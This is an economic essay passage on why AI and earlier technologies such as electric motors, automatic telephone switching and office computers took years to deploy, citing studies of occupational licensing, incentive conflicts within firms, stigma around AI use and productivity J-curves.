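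Incumbents can do the most damage when they control enforcement. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a licensing board where six of the eight members were practising dentists. Dentists had complained about beauticians and others who whitened teeth, mostly objecting to their low prices. The board sent at least 47 letters telling these providers and their suppliers to stop, and many did.

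State agencies are usually exempt from federal competition law. In 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by people active in the market they regulate keeps that exemption only if the state actively supervises it. The court reasoned that such members have a private stake in keeping rivals out, so someone without that stake must check their decisions. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, relied on the ruling when it sued North Carolina's bar that year, and they settled within months.

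But the ruling doesn't apply to rules that the state itself adopts. South Carolina's eye-test ban is exempt because the legislature passed it, and state supreme courts have similar protection when they make rules for lawyers. An incumbent profession is therefore safer from competition law when it persuades a legislature than when it acts through its own board.

### How much of the delay is justified?

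A rule's delay is justified only while it prevents more harm than it causes, or while it produces evidence that could change the decision. The harm from waiting depends on what people do in the meantime. For example, a ban on non-lawyer advice can leave a New Yorker facing a debt lawsuit with no advice at all, which can be worse than advice that isn't as good as a lawyer's.

If a treatment has caused no serious harm in *n* patients, one can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of serious harm is below 3/*n*. After Nolla's first 100 patients, a clean record would rule out rates above about 3 percent. After 500 patients, the limit would be 0.6 percent, and ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients. Checking every prescription in advance for that many patients would be very expensive. Nolla's sampled reviews and reports of every side effect are a cheaper way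 to keep looking for rare harm while patients use the service, whereas a complete ban produces no evidence about how often harm occurs.

AI is easier to test than a new doctor in one respect, because a company can run the same system on thousands of past cases before it treats anyone. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases. But a single fault in the system can affect every patient at once, whereas a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. This is a reason to keep monitoring AI after launch and to test it again after each update.

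Regulators can also set a standard that no human would meet. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board report that doctors agree with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agree with each other. If two doctors agree on renewals only about 91 percent of the time, a 95 percent threshold like Nolla's would reject a competent doctor. Agreement may be higher for acne, where there are few treatments to choose from. A fairer test would compare how many potentially harmful errors the AI and doctors make.

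Utah is considering about 40 more proposals and several permanent systems, including one in which AI would qualify for something like a doctor's licence after a supervised "digital residency". Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Under Utah's current rules, each waiver lasts at most three years, after which the old restriction applies again. If Doctronic's renewals prove safe by then, it would be hard to justify restoring the restriction as a precaution.

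## Workers and managers inside the firm

Even where the law allows AI and a firm's owners would profit from it, the employees who have to make it work may lose if it succeeds. Suppose a law firm charges fixed fees, so its partners keep whatever AI saves, but still pays junior lawyers a bonus for recording 1,900 hours a year. A lawyer who uses AI to finish a ten-hour brief in four hours has to find six more hours of work to earn the same bonus. The firm could solve this by basing the bonus on finished briefs instead of hours.

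Two other obstacles could remain after that change. The lawyer may worry about looking lazy or dispensable. Even if every lawyer were keen, the firm might have to change many linked jobs at once. Partners would have more drafts to check each week, and trainees who used to learn by drafting would need another way to learn.

### A better way to cut footballs

The clearest evidence on pay comes from Sialkot, Pakistan, where 135 football makers produce about 30 million balls a year. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) describe the results of giving some of these firms a better tool in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*.

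Most footballs have 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Hexagons fit together neatly, but cutting pentagons wasted 20 to 24 percent of each sheet. The researchers designed a die that packs the pentagons more tightly and raises the yield from about 250 per sheet to 272. Even with slower cutting, the new die lowers the typical firm's costs by about 0.8 percent, in an industry with profit margins of about 8 percent. The median firm would save $413 a month and recover its start-up costs within 43 days.

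In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and showed their cutters how to use it. They gave another 18 firms $300 in cash and 79 firms nothing. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with the die. One of the 79 had also done so. It was one of the largest firms in the city and had bought 32 of the dies, so a flaw in the die is unlikely to explain the low take-up elsewhere.

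When the researchers asked 18 of the firms that had not adopted the die for their main reason, ten said their cutters were unwilling to use it. More than 90 percent of firms in the city paid cutters purely by the piece, while the large firm that bought its own dies paid a monthly salary and a bonus. In later tests, cutters took an average of 2 minutes 52 seconds per sheet with the new die, compared with the usual 2 minutes 15 seconds. Although the new die yields more pentagons per sheet, cutters using it would still make about 15 percent fewer an hour. If pentagons take up a third of cutting time, as the researchers assume, a cutter's pay would fall by about 5 percent while the owner kept the saving on leather. Cutters might get faster with practice, but they couldn't be sure of that beforehand.

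Owners could have made up the difference cheaply, because the cutters' labour accounts for less than 1 percent of the cost of a ball. But they depended on the cutters to tell them whether the die was any good. One cutter privately told the research team that he could get ten to twelve extra panels per sheet with the die, then told the owner that it yielded only two to four. The owner asked him to cut a sheet on the spot, saw the result, and later adopted the die.

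That demonstration was part of a second experiment, which began in September 2013 with the 31 firms from the original group that were still in business. All of them got a reminder about the die and the offer of another demonstration. The researchers also explained the pay conflict to the owners of 15 randomly chosen firms. In each of these firms, they offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, roughly a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could work with the new die. Ten of the 15 firms accepted.

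| | Firms offered the payment | Firms given only the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 15 | 16 |
| Already using the die | 2 | 3 |
| Adopted within six months | 5 of the other 13 | 0 of the other 13 |
| Adopted in the six months after that | 0 | 1 |

The sample is small, but chance is an unlikely explanation. Atkin and colleagues calculated the effect for every possible way of dividing the firms between the two groups, and none gave a larger effect at six months. The money probably didn't work simply by covering the cost of switching, because the payments came to $320 per firm, including $50 for overheads, which is less than the median firm would save in a month. The effect of the money alone is harder to judge, since the owners in that group had also heard why their cutters might object.

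The owners could have offered such a bonus themselves. When the researchers asked why they hadn't, the most common answer was that workers would then expect more bonuses in future.

Firms in Sialkot had adopted an earlier tool much more smoothly. In 1994 they began using a die that cut two pentagons at once, so cutters could cut more pieces an hour. All 14 owners who could remember the timing said they had adopted it within six months of hearing about it, and 23 of 24 reported no resistance. Workers paid by the piece welcome tools that speed them up. AI should therefore appeal to a freelance translator who charges by the word, but much less to a junior lawyer with a target for recorded hours.

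### Why AT&T took until 1978 to replace its operators

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, took decades to automate the work of operators who connected calls by plugging wires into switchboards. A bonus would not have solved this problem. Almon Strowger, an undertaker, invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and automated its last exchange, on an island off California, in June 1978.

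AT&T wanted automatic switching, which its engineers expected to reduce the number of telephone operators it needed by 70 to 80 percent. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, operators made up more than half of its workforce, and it was struggling to find enough suitable recruits. It also had the capital and made its own equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, argue that adoption was delayed largely because the operators' work was so closely tied to everything else the company did.

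Operators took calls, timed them, wrote the billing tickets, and helped callers who didn't know how to reach someone. A telephone number was the name of an exchange followed by four digits, and callers said the name aloud to the operator. AT&T printed letters next to the numbers on the dial so that callers could dial the name instead. It also had to issue new telephones and directories, rewire or replace buildings, and teach the public to dial. Shifting costs from wages to machinery changed its accounts, and regulators had to approve any change in prices. The managers of its regional companies doubted that the automatic switches would be reliable or save money, and head office had to persuade them.

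Census records show that the number of telephone operators in a town fell by nearly 50 percent after its exchange switched to dialling, while the number of clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers rose. Some operators stayed on to handle long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

Large exchanges gained most from automatic switching because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers. A network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is 4,950 for 100 subscribers and almost 50 million for 10,000. Feigenbaum and Gross's model assumes that the cost of manual switching rises in proportion to possible connections. This probably exaggerates the growth in cost, since no subscriber calls all the others, but operators in big cities had to pass calls through more exchanges and learn more names. By 1940 automatic switching had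 reached 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in their data and only 7 percent of those outside the top 500.

Only part of the 90 years between invention and completion counts as a deployment lag. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s showed no real savings. In 1917 the company began advising its regional companies to automate in large cities, and by 1940 about 60 percent of its network used dialling. Measured from 1917 to 1940, the lag was a little over 20 years, including the Great Depression. Many small towns waited longer because automation wasn't yet profitable there.

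As a monopoly, AT&T was under little pressure to automate quickly. But regulators limited its return on capital, so investing in switches gave it grounds to ask for higher prices. Britain automated its exchanges between 1912 and 1976, and Australia between 1912 and 1991, which suggests that American regulation wasn't to blame for AT&T's slow pace. Because the state ran the telephones in both countries, the comparison can't show whether competition would have been quicker.

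AI will be easier to deploy for tasks that are separate from other people's work. A translator can use it without changing anyone else's job, but a hospital that uses AI to read scans may have to change appointments, records and how doctors hand over patients. Much of the preparation for AI happens in software, which is quicker to change than equipment such as telephone exchanges, but people still have to agree on who does what.

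### Hidden use and the opinion of colleagues

AT&T's telephone operators had good reason to fear for their jobs. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross traced them through later censuses and found that a decade after automation they were more likely than comparable women to be out of work or in lower-paid jobs. An office worker can keep their use of a chatbot secret, which an operator could not do with a new exchange.

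In a survey of more than 1,000 American workers by WalkMe, which sells software that helps employees use other software, 48.8 percent admitted hiding their use of AI to avoid being judged (Lichtenberg, 2025). In WalkMe's next survey, of 2,037 workers, 32.5 percent had passed off AI's work as their own, down from 48.7 percent a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026).

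When workers hide their use of AI, the firm misses much of the benefit. If an analyst uses AI to write a weekly report in four hours instead of ten and tells nobody, the employer still gets one report a week. The firm can't assign the analyst more work or teach the method to others.

It is less clear whether people hide their use of AI because they fear losing their jobs. BriefGlance's *45% of Employees Conceal AI Use at Work, Citing Perception Fears* summarises a survey of 500 people in which only 24 percent of employees mentioned job security, about half the share that employers had assumed. But Caldwell (2026), in *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI*, cites a survey of 1,000 employees by ResumeBuilder, a careers website. Among workers worried about layoffs, 62.8 percent had never told their manager that AI was doing some of their work, and at companies that had already made layoffs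 the figure was 74.3 percent. These commercial surveys are weak evidence, but their results are compatible. Embarrassment may be the more common reason, and fear of job loss may matter more once colleagues have started to lose their jobs.

Workers' embarrassment about using AI has some basis. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. In one, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees and rated those who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got help from a colleague or no help at all. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed reviewers identical code, and those who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9 percent lower. Across 13 studies, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026), in *The AI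 Penalty*, found that people also paid AI users less, including when they paid actual freelancers real money.

Participants in such experiments mostly judge strangers, and a manager who has worked with someone for years may be harder to sway. The fear of being judged matters for deployment only if it changes how people work. Almog (2026) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* by hiring 450 freelancers to sort images using AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings would help decide who was invited back at double the pay. Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, and others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

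| | AI use hidden from the evaluator | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| How often workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5 percent | 26.2 percent |
| Final accuracy | 79.1 percent | 76.4 percent |

The workers gave up accuracy to look less dependent on AI, even though they knew the evaluator was told to judge them only on expected accuracy. Telling them the evaluator had heard about their good track record made no difference. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, they marked people down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong. Still, workers whose AI use was visible switched to the AI's recommendation only about 14 percent less often. An effect of that size would reduce the benefit of AI at work but would not prevent its use.

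The penalty also depends on the task and on who is judging. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) reports that it disappeared when the task was clearly suited to AI, such as writing personalised emails. Participants who often used AI themselves tended to prefer job candidates who used it daily. If using AI makes people judge other users less harshly, the stigma should fade as more people use it, and the fall in WalkMe's figures may be an early sign.

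*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey covering 47 countries, found that managers were more likely than other employees to use and trust AI at work, and to report that their organisation used it and supported its responsible use. Managers may get the tools and training first, or they may know of policies that have never reached their staff. A manager who answers a survey for the whole firm may therefore overstate the official use of AI and miss the hidden use.

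Managers can have their own reasons to hold back from adopting AI. If a manager's pay and rank depend on the size of the department, AI that does the staff's work threatens the manager's existing position, which is a small-scale version of the replacement effect. The experiments on AI users' reputations don't test this. A useful test would compare managers whose pay depends on headcount with those paid for results.

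### A port contract that bans full automation

A union can resist automation more effectively than an individual worker because it can negotiate limits on it into a contract. In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days over pay and automation. In February 2025 its members ratified a six-year contract that raises wages by about 62 percent over its term and keeps a ban on fully automated terminals. Employers may introduce equipment that people still operate, on terms that protect existing jobs.

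The contract clearly shows workers delaying a technology that some employers want. It covers a whole coastline, so a shipping company can't avoid it by moving to the next port. Its economic cost is less certain, because the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that ports had seen mixed results from automation, and some terminals might have kept their crane operators anyway. The ban runs until September 2030, when employers can offer the union something in return for lifting it.

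Few office workers whose tasks AI can do have this kind of power. Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and a law firm's associates or a bank's analysts are usually not members. They can't forbid the use of AI, but they can hide what it does for them or use it half-heartedly.

### How long badly run firms survive

The main objection is that competition should solve the problem. A firm that lets its cutters talk it out of a profitable tool will have higher costs than its rivals and eventually lose its customers to them. On this view, conflicts inside firms explain why some firms adopt slowly, but not why a whole economy would.

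Sialkot counts against this objection, because its firms sell almost all their footballs in competitive export markets and most of them still ignored the die. Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that competition works slowly. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India, where many firms lacked basic routines such as tracking stock and recording faults. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. Nine years after the experiment, the plants that received the advice had dropped about half of the new practices. They were still well ahead of the plants that hadn't received it, and competition had not driven all the lagging firms out of business.

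These Indian firms had some protection from imports, so bad management may have lasted longer there than it would in a more open market. But the economist Chad Syverson found that in American manufacturing too, a plant near the top of the productivity range in a narrowly defined industry typically made almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. Atkin and colleagues cite a classic study of large American iron and steel firms, in which half took more than ten years to adopt new coke ovens or continuous annealing lines (equipment for heat-treating steel), though all eventually did. Some of that delay may have been sensible, since a firm with a working oven has little reason to scrap it.

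More competition doesn't always speed up investment either. Feigenbaum and Gross cite research finding that American cement plants were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns where they faced more competitors. A plant that shares its market with several others has less output over which to spread the cost of a kiln.

The more a technology saves relative to a firm's profit margin, the faster competition hurts firms that are slow to adopt it. Suppose every firm spends $92 to make a product it sells for $100. A method that cuts costs by 1 percent, like the Sialkot die, lets an adopter lower its price by about 90 cents without losing profit. A rival that matches the new price without adopting the method still makes about $7 on each sale and can carry on for decades. If AI cuts costs by 15 percent, the adopter's cost falls to about $78. It can charge $90 and make more than before, while a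 rival that matches this price without AI loses $2 on every sale.

Conflicts inside firms could therefore delay many small uses of AI for a decade or more, even in competitive markets. They are much less likely to delay uses that save more than a firm's whole margin, if customers can switch to a cheaper seller.

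## What electrification and computing show about the length of delays

Electric motors drove half of all factory machinery about 35 years after the first one was installed in an American factory. Factory owners kept the savings from motors, and most had competitors, so they had little reason to hold the technology back. The history of factory electricity, and later of office computers, therefore gives a rough idea of how long deployment takes when incumbents mostly want it. The economic historian Paul David compared the two technologies in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when many economists wondered why computers had done so little for growth.

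### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to rows of machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. When a shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room and sometimes the whole factory. Belts ran between floors through holes that could spread a fire, and workers had to keep thousands of oil drips filled.

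Factories replaced this system in stages:

| Arrangement | What the motors drove | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Electric line shaft drive | The old shafts, usually from one large motor | Only the source of power |
| Group drive | A short shaft for each group of machines | Each workshop could run on its own and face any direction |
| Unit drive | One machine each | Machines could stand wherever the work needed them |

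In the mid-1890s a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, ran 1,200 looms from one motor through the existing shafts. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, already used group drive, with 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 workshops. Unit drive became the usual method only in the 1920s, and a few older plants were still turning line shafts with electric motors in the 1960s.

Electric motors made up less than 5 percent of American factories' capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. These shares include both motors that turned old line shafts and motors built into modern lathes, so they overstate how much the way factories worked had changed.

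Saving energy was a weak reason to switch. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production, so the saving was at most 0.75 percent of that cost. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

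Once electric motors replaced the shafts and belts that drove factory machines, managers could place the machines in the order of the work, so labourers spent less time carrying materials back and forth. Overhead cranes could travel where belts used to hang, the rooms were brighter and cleaner, and machines ran at a steadier speed. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30 percent with the same space, machines and workers. Manufacturers who had benefited from motors were probably more willing to report their results than those who hadn't.

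*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) provides better evidence, covering 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Comparing each mill with itself over time, Damron found that electrification raised output per worker by about 10 percent relative to mills that did not electrify. Output relative to labour, machinery and power combined rose by 9 percent, so extra machines and power explain little of the gain. Mills did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth after electrifying. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were more productive than those that combined it with steam or water.

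Damron concludes that most of the gain came from reorganising the factory. Damron infers this by elimination, since the records don't show where the machines stood. They also don't separate group drive from unit drive, which may be one reason the gain is smaller than in Crocker's reports.

For the country as a whole, the big gains came late. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, calculate that manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Electricity was one possible cause, and rising wages were another. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher than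 a decade earlier. This gave manufacturers a new reason to save labour just as they were getting better means of doing it. Damron cites estimates that electrification accounts for between a quarter and a half of manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

### Old factories, dear power and missing know-how

A factory owner could want electricity and still be right to wait. Suppose a roll of cloth costs $90 to make in a steam-powered factory and $80 in an electrified one, and building either kind adds $12 a roll over the factory's life. A newcomer compares $102 for steam with $92 for electricity and builds the electrified factory. The owner of a working steam factory has already paid for the building, so they compare $90 with $92 and keep using steam. If repairs to the old factory add $3 a roll, steam costs $93 and the owner should switch.

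This owner is slow because the firm is established, but the owner's interest does not conflict with everyone else's. Scrapping the steam factory would use $92 worth of labour and materials to replace a factory that costs $90 to run. David and Wright think the largest cause of delay before the 1920s was that old plants were still worth running. The North Carolina mills fit this explanation, because mills with steam engines were more likely to electrify than mills with water wheels, whose owners had sunk more money into their power source.

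Expensive electricity also held factories back. In the early 1890s steam was still cheaper for plants that needed a lot of power, so for them the deployment lag had not yet begun. Many factories with electric motors had to generate their own current. On-site generators powered 64 percent of factories' motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919 electric utilities supplied 57 percent. Steam turbines and long-distance transmission had made the utilities' power cheaper. The utilities had also largely escaped regulation by town governments, which made it easier to raise money for regional networks.

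Damron found that North Carolina factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those over 70 kilometres away. Factories between 30 and 70 kilometres away were no more likely to use it than the most distant group.

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) challenges the idea that reorganising factories took decades. It compares industries that had always needed a lot of power with those that needed little, in large urban counties near and far from hydroelectric plants. Near the plants, the power-intensive industries were already pulling ahead in productivity by 1900. By 1920 their advantage had grown about 10 percent faster there than in other counties. When the researchers ignored location and compared only industries, they found the long national lag that earlier historians had described.

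This evidence suggests that the gains spread slowly across the country because cheap power spread slowly, and that factories with cheap power reorganised fairly quickly. But the data cover whole industries within a county, so they can't show whether old factories converted or new ones opened close to the power. If most of the gain came from new factories, David and Wright could still be right about the old ones.

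Manufacturers also had to learn how to use motors, and their suppliers had to redesign the machines. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their products for individual motors. As late as 1926, a General Electric specialist found it hard to choose between group drive and unit drive without knowing all the details of a factory. Some sellers of electricity supplied the expertise themselves. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free.

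A lack of money may have delayed some firms. Factories owned by corporations were much more likely to use electricity than those owned by individuals or partnerships, mostly because they had more capital.

These histories don't identify owners protecting their existing profits as an important cause of delay. Factories sold cloth, bolts and locomotives rather than hours of work, so owners who could make them faster had more to sell. But the historians relied largely on engineering journals and production figures, where owners would have had little reason to admit this motive.

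Some workers had more to lose from electrification. In the North Carolina mills, it raised the wages of the best-paid men by about 4.5 percent and of the best-paid women by about 3.5 percent, but did not raise the wages of the lowest-paid. In the 1920s, textile workers complained of having to tend more machines. Damron does not measure whether such complaints slowed electrification.

The share of North Carolina cotton mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. AT&T took about as long to automate most of its network after deciding to do so, although it was a monopoly and the mills had hundreds of rivals. This similarity gives some reason to doubt that competition alone makes deployment quick, though the two technologies are too different for a strict comparison.

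### Whether new firms led the change

Utilities found it easier to sell electricity to manufacturers who were building a factory than to those who already generated their own power. They also sold to small firms that had previously rented both floor space and shaft power in large buildings. In some places these firms were the main source of growth. Devine doesn't count how many of the electrified factories belonged to new firms.

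An earlier change, from water power to steam, is better recorded. *Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) traces American flour and lumber mills through the surviving census records from 1850 to 1880. New mills were four times as likely to use steam as established water-powered mills, even though the larger established mills had more to gain from it. The researchers estimate that switching cost a mill about two months' revenue, and that around 90 percent of this was money already sunk in dams, wheels and other works that the owner couldn't easily sell.

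Switching costs continued to slow the spread of steam as new mills replaced old ones. Only 2 percent of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850. A small miller opening in 1860 might sensibly choose water, because a steam engine was expensive to buy and needed a trained engineer however little it was used. Ten years later steam was cheaper and the mill had grown, but the miller already owned a working water wheel. New firms kept becoming incumbents with the old technology, a pattern that Hornbeck and colleagues call "recurring lock-in".

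Some of this waiting was bad for the economy as a whole. Each steam-powered mill gave the area more mechanics and more experience with steam, which made steam more useful to the next mill. A miller deciding whether to switch had no reason to count that benefit to others.

*Technological Stickiness* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that steam took 100 years to reach its peak in these industries. Yet a mill could switch to steam without changing much else, because steam engines and water wheels both supplied turning power. Lags can therefore be long even when little work needs to be redesigned. In the paper's model, steam would have spread quickly, even with the same switching costs, if it had been cheap to start using and more expensive to run. Small new firms would then have chosen it from the beginning.

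### Computers and the missing productivity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000), American output per hour grew by only 0.83 percent a year between 1988 and 1996, compared with about 3.1 percent between 1950 and 1972. The slowdown was puzzling because firms had meanwhile put computers on desks throughout their offices.

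Economists offered three kinds of explanation: the statistics missed some of the benefits, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the benefits were real but would take decades of reorganisation to appear. David favoured the last and compared computers with electric motors, whose largest effect on productivity came decades after factories first installed them.

Even a technology that is spreading fast adds little to economic growth while it is a small part of the economy, which explains part of the puzzle. David cites calculations by the economist Daniel Sichel for 1987 to 1993, when the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year and software by about 15 percent. Hardware accounted for only about 0.9 percent of national income and software about 0.7 percent, so together they added about 0.26 percentage points a year to economic growth (the sum of each growth rate multiplied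 by its income share). David accepted this but thought it did not explain the collapse in productivity growth.

American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s and slowed again in the mid-2000s. This acceleration fits David's account, but a single episode lasting about a decade is weak evidence for a general law about new technologies.

Studies of individual firms are more informative. In 2003 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt published a study of whether firms that added more computers also had faster productivity growth, using data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, the gain was about the same as from an ordinary investment of the same size. Over five to seven years, it was up to five times as large. They argued that firms spent those years changing how they worked, and that the larger gain came from both the computers and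 these changes. Errors in the computer data could also have made the one-year gain look too small, so reorganisation may not explain the whole difference.

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein studied large organisations that were replacing mainframes, which are big central computers, with networks of smaller machines. Buying the hardware was easier than rewriting programs and working out new procedures. They called this further work *co-invention* because the users did part of the inventing. Organisations with complicated custom systems tended to move late, even when they had a lot to gain. For example, a bank whose accounts depended on 20 years of specially written programs had good reason to be careful, whatever the new machines cost.

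### The productivity J-curve

Time that staff spend on reorganisation can make a successful technology look like a failure, because statistics count the firm's wages and sales but mostly omit the value of better procedures and cleaner data. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the result the *productivity J-curve* because measured productivity first dips and then rises above its starting point.

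Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of output a year. For one year, ten of them stop their usual work to prepare the firm's data and redesign its procedures for AI. The new procedures last five years and add $300,000 a year to output.

| Year | Output that statistics count | Investment they miss | Measured output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | None | $100,000 |
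| 1 | $9 million | $1 million | $90,000 |
| 2 to 6 | $10.3 million a year | None | $103,000 |

In year 1 measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although the staff are as productive as ever, because what they made isn't counted. In year 2 it jumps by 14 percent, mostly because the ten employees have gone back to their usual work. Of the extra $300,000 a year behind the later 3 percent improvement, $200,000 only recovers the $1 million that the firm spent, so the true gain is $100,000. The statistics therefore understate productivity at first and overstate it later.

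The same dip appears in national figures only while hidden investment is growing faster than the returns on earlier investment. If the same number of firms reorganised every year, the losses of firms starting to reorganise would roughly cancel out the gains of firms that had finished.

In their 2021 paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated how much of this investment had accompanied computer hardware and software. With it included, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official measure. They inferred the size of the hidden investment partly from firms' stock-market values, so the estimate depends on investors having valued those firms correctly.

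*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, looks for the J-curve in AI, using US Census Bureau data on manufacturers in 2017 and 2021, before generative AI was in wide use. Firms that adopted AI in production at first became less productive and less profitable. They also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which suggests that AI was disrupting the main production process. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others, provided they survived. Leaving out the adopters that failed makes the later part of the curve look better.

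The initial losses were largest at older firms. About a third of the loss at older establishments came from dropping structured ways of managing production, such as tracking targets. Older firms may therefore delay because adopting AI causes them larger initial losses, whether or not their managers have profit or position to protect.

### How long delays usually last, and whether they are getting shorter

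Historical lags look very different depending on where one starts and stops counting:

| Technology | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in US flour and lumber mills | Introduction | Peak use | About 100 |
| Electric motors in US factories | First factory motor, about 1883 | Half of capacity for driving machinery, about 1918 | About 35 |
| Electricity in North Carolina cotton mills | 5 percent of mills, 1905 | 83 percent of mills, 1926 | 21 |
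| Personal computers in US homes | First mass-market model, 1981 | Most homes | About 20 |

The figure for home computers comes from Appel and colleagues, who also note that electricity reached farm households over 30 years after it reached cities. Strictly, a deployment lag begins when a technology first becomes profitable for the typical user, and none of these periods starts at that point. The 35-year period for factory motors falls to about 23 years if it is counted from 1895, when large-scale hydroelectric power became available at Niagara Falls. Even 1895 is too early a start for a factory far from cheap power.

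The broadest base rate comes from a 2010 study by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, which estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over the previous two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Lags varied widely between countries and technologies, and were shorter for newer technologies.

That 45-year average measures adoption, meaning how long a technology took to arrive in a country, rather than deployment. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the gap between when rich and poor countries got a technology had narrowed, but the gap in how intensively they used it had widened. Faster arrival is therefore poor evidence that people will soon use a technology widely.

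We also can't infer how long an economy takes from the time one firm needs, because firms don't all start together. Suppose, for illustration, that each firm needs six years to reorganise, as Brynjolfsson and Hitt's results might suggest, and that firms start at an even rate over 15 years. Half of them will have finished after 13.5 years and the last after 21. If better tools cut the work to three years but firms start no sooner, half will have finished after 10.5 years. That time will get much shorter only if something makes firms start earlier, such as a large saving or a competitor taking their customers.

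### Where AI differs from motors and computers

Most of the reasons factories delayed electrification are weaker or absent for AI, because office workers can start using it on equipment their firms already own. A law firm, for example, has no old machinery to write off and needs no new building. An AI subscription costs little at first and more as use grows. In Hornbeck and colleagues' model, steam would have spread rapidly if its costs had followed this pattern. Small new firms can adopt AI immediately, so they need not start with the old method and get stuck with it.

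There are exceptions. A hospital may have spent heavily on a records system that AI can't easily read, and replacing it is a real cost, like replacing a line shaft. Professionals have also spent years learning skills that AI may make less valuable. Unlike a dam, these skills don't have to be scrapped when a firm starts using AI, but professionals may be just as reluctant to see them lose value.

AI also reaches firms over a network that already exists. Factories beyond the reach of the power lines had to wait or generate their own electricity, whereas a firm with an internet connection can use the same AI however far it is from a data centre. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right that factories changed quickly once they had cheap power, AI avoids what may have been the largest cause of the national delay in electrification. But if old factories were the larger cause, as David and Wright believe,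 the existing network makes less difference.

Electric motors and computers also improved while they were being adopted. Motors got cheaper and easier to run, and computers improved much faster than motors did. Some of this progress helped users directly, but new computers often meant rewriting programs that had worked on the old ones. AI could differ by doing part of the adaptation itself. For example, an AI system can write the program that connects it to a firm's records. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the point that AI may speed up its own spread if it takes over the job of working out how to apply new technologies, which skilled workers used to do.

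The need to redesign work remains the strongest part of the analogy. A law firm that uses AI to draft contracts but sends each draft through the same partners and meetings resembles the mill in Taftville that put a new motor on its old shafts. It saves some drafting time. For a larger gain, people at the firm may have to agree on which contracts need a partner and how to find the AI's mistakes without reading everything twice.

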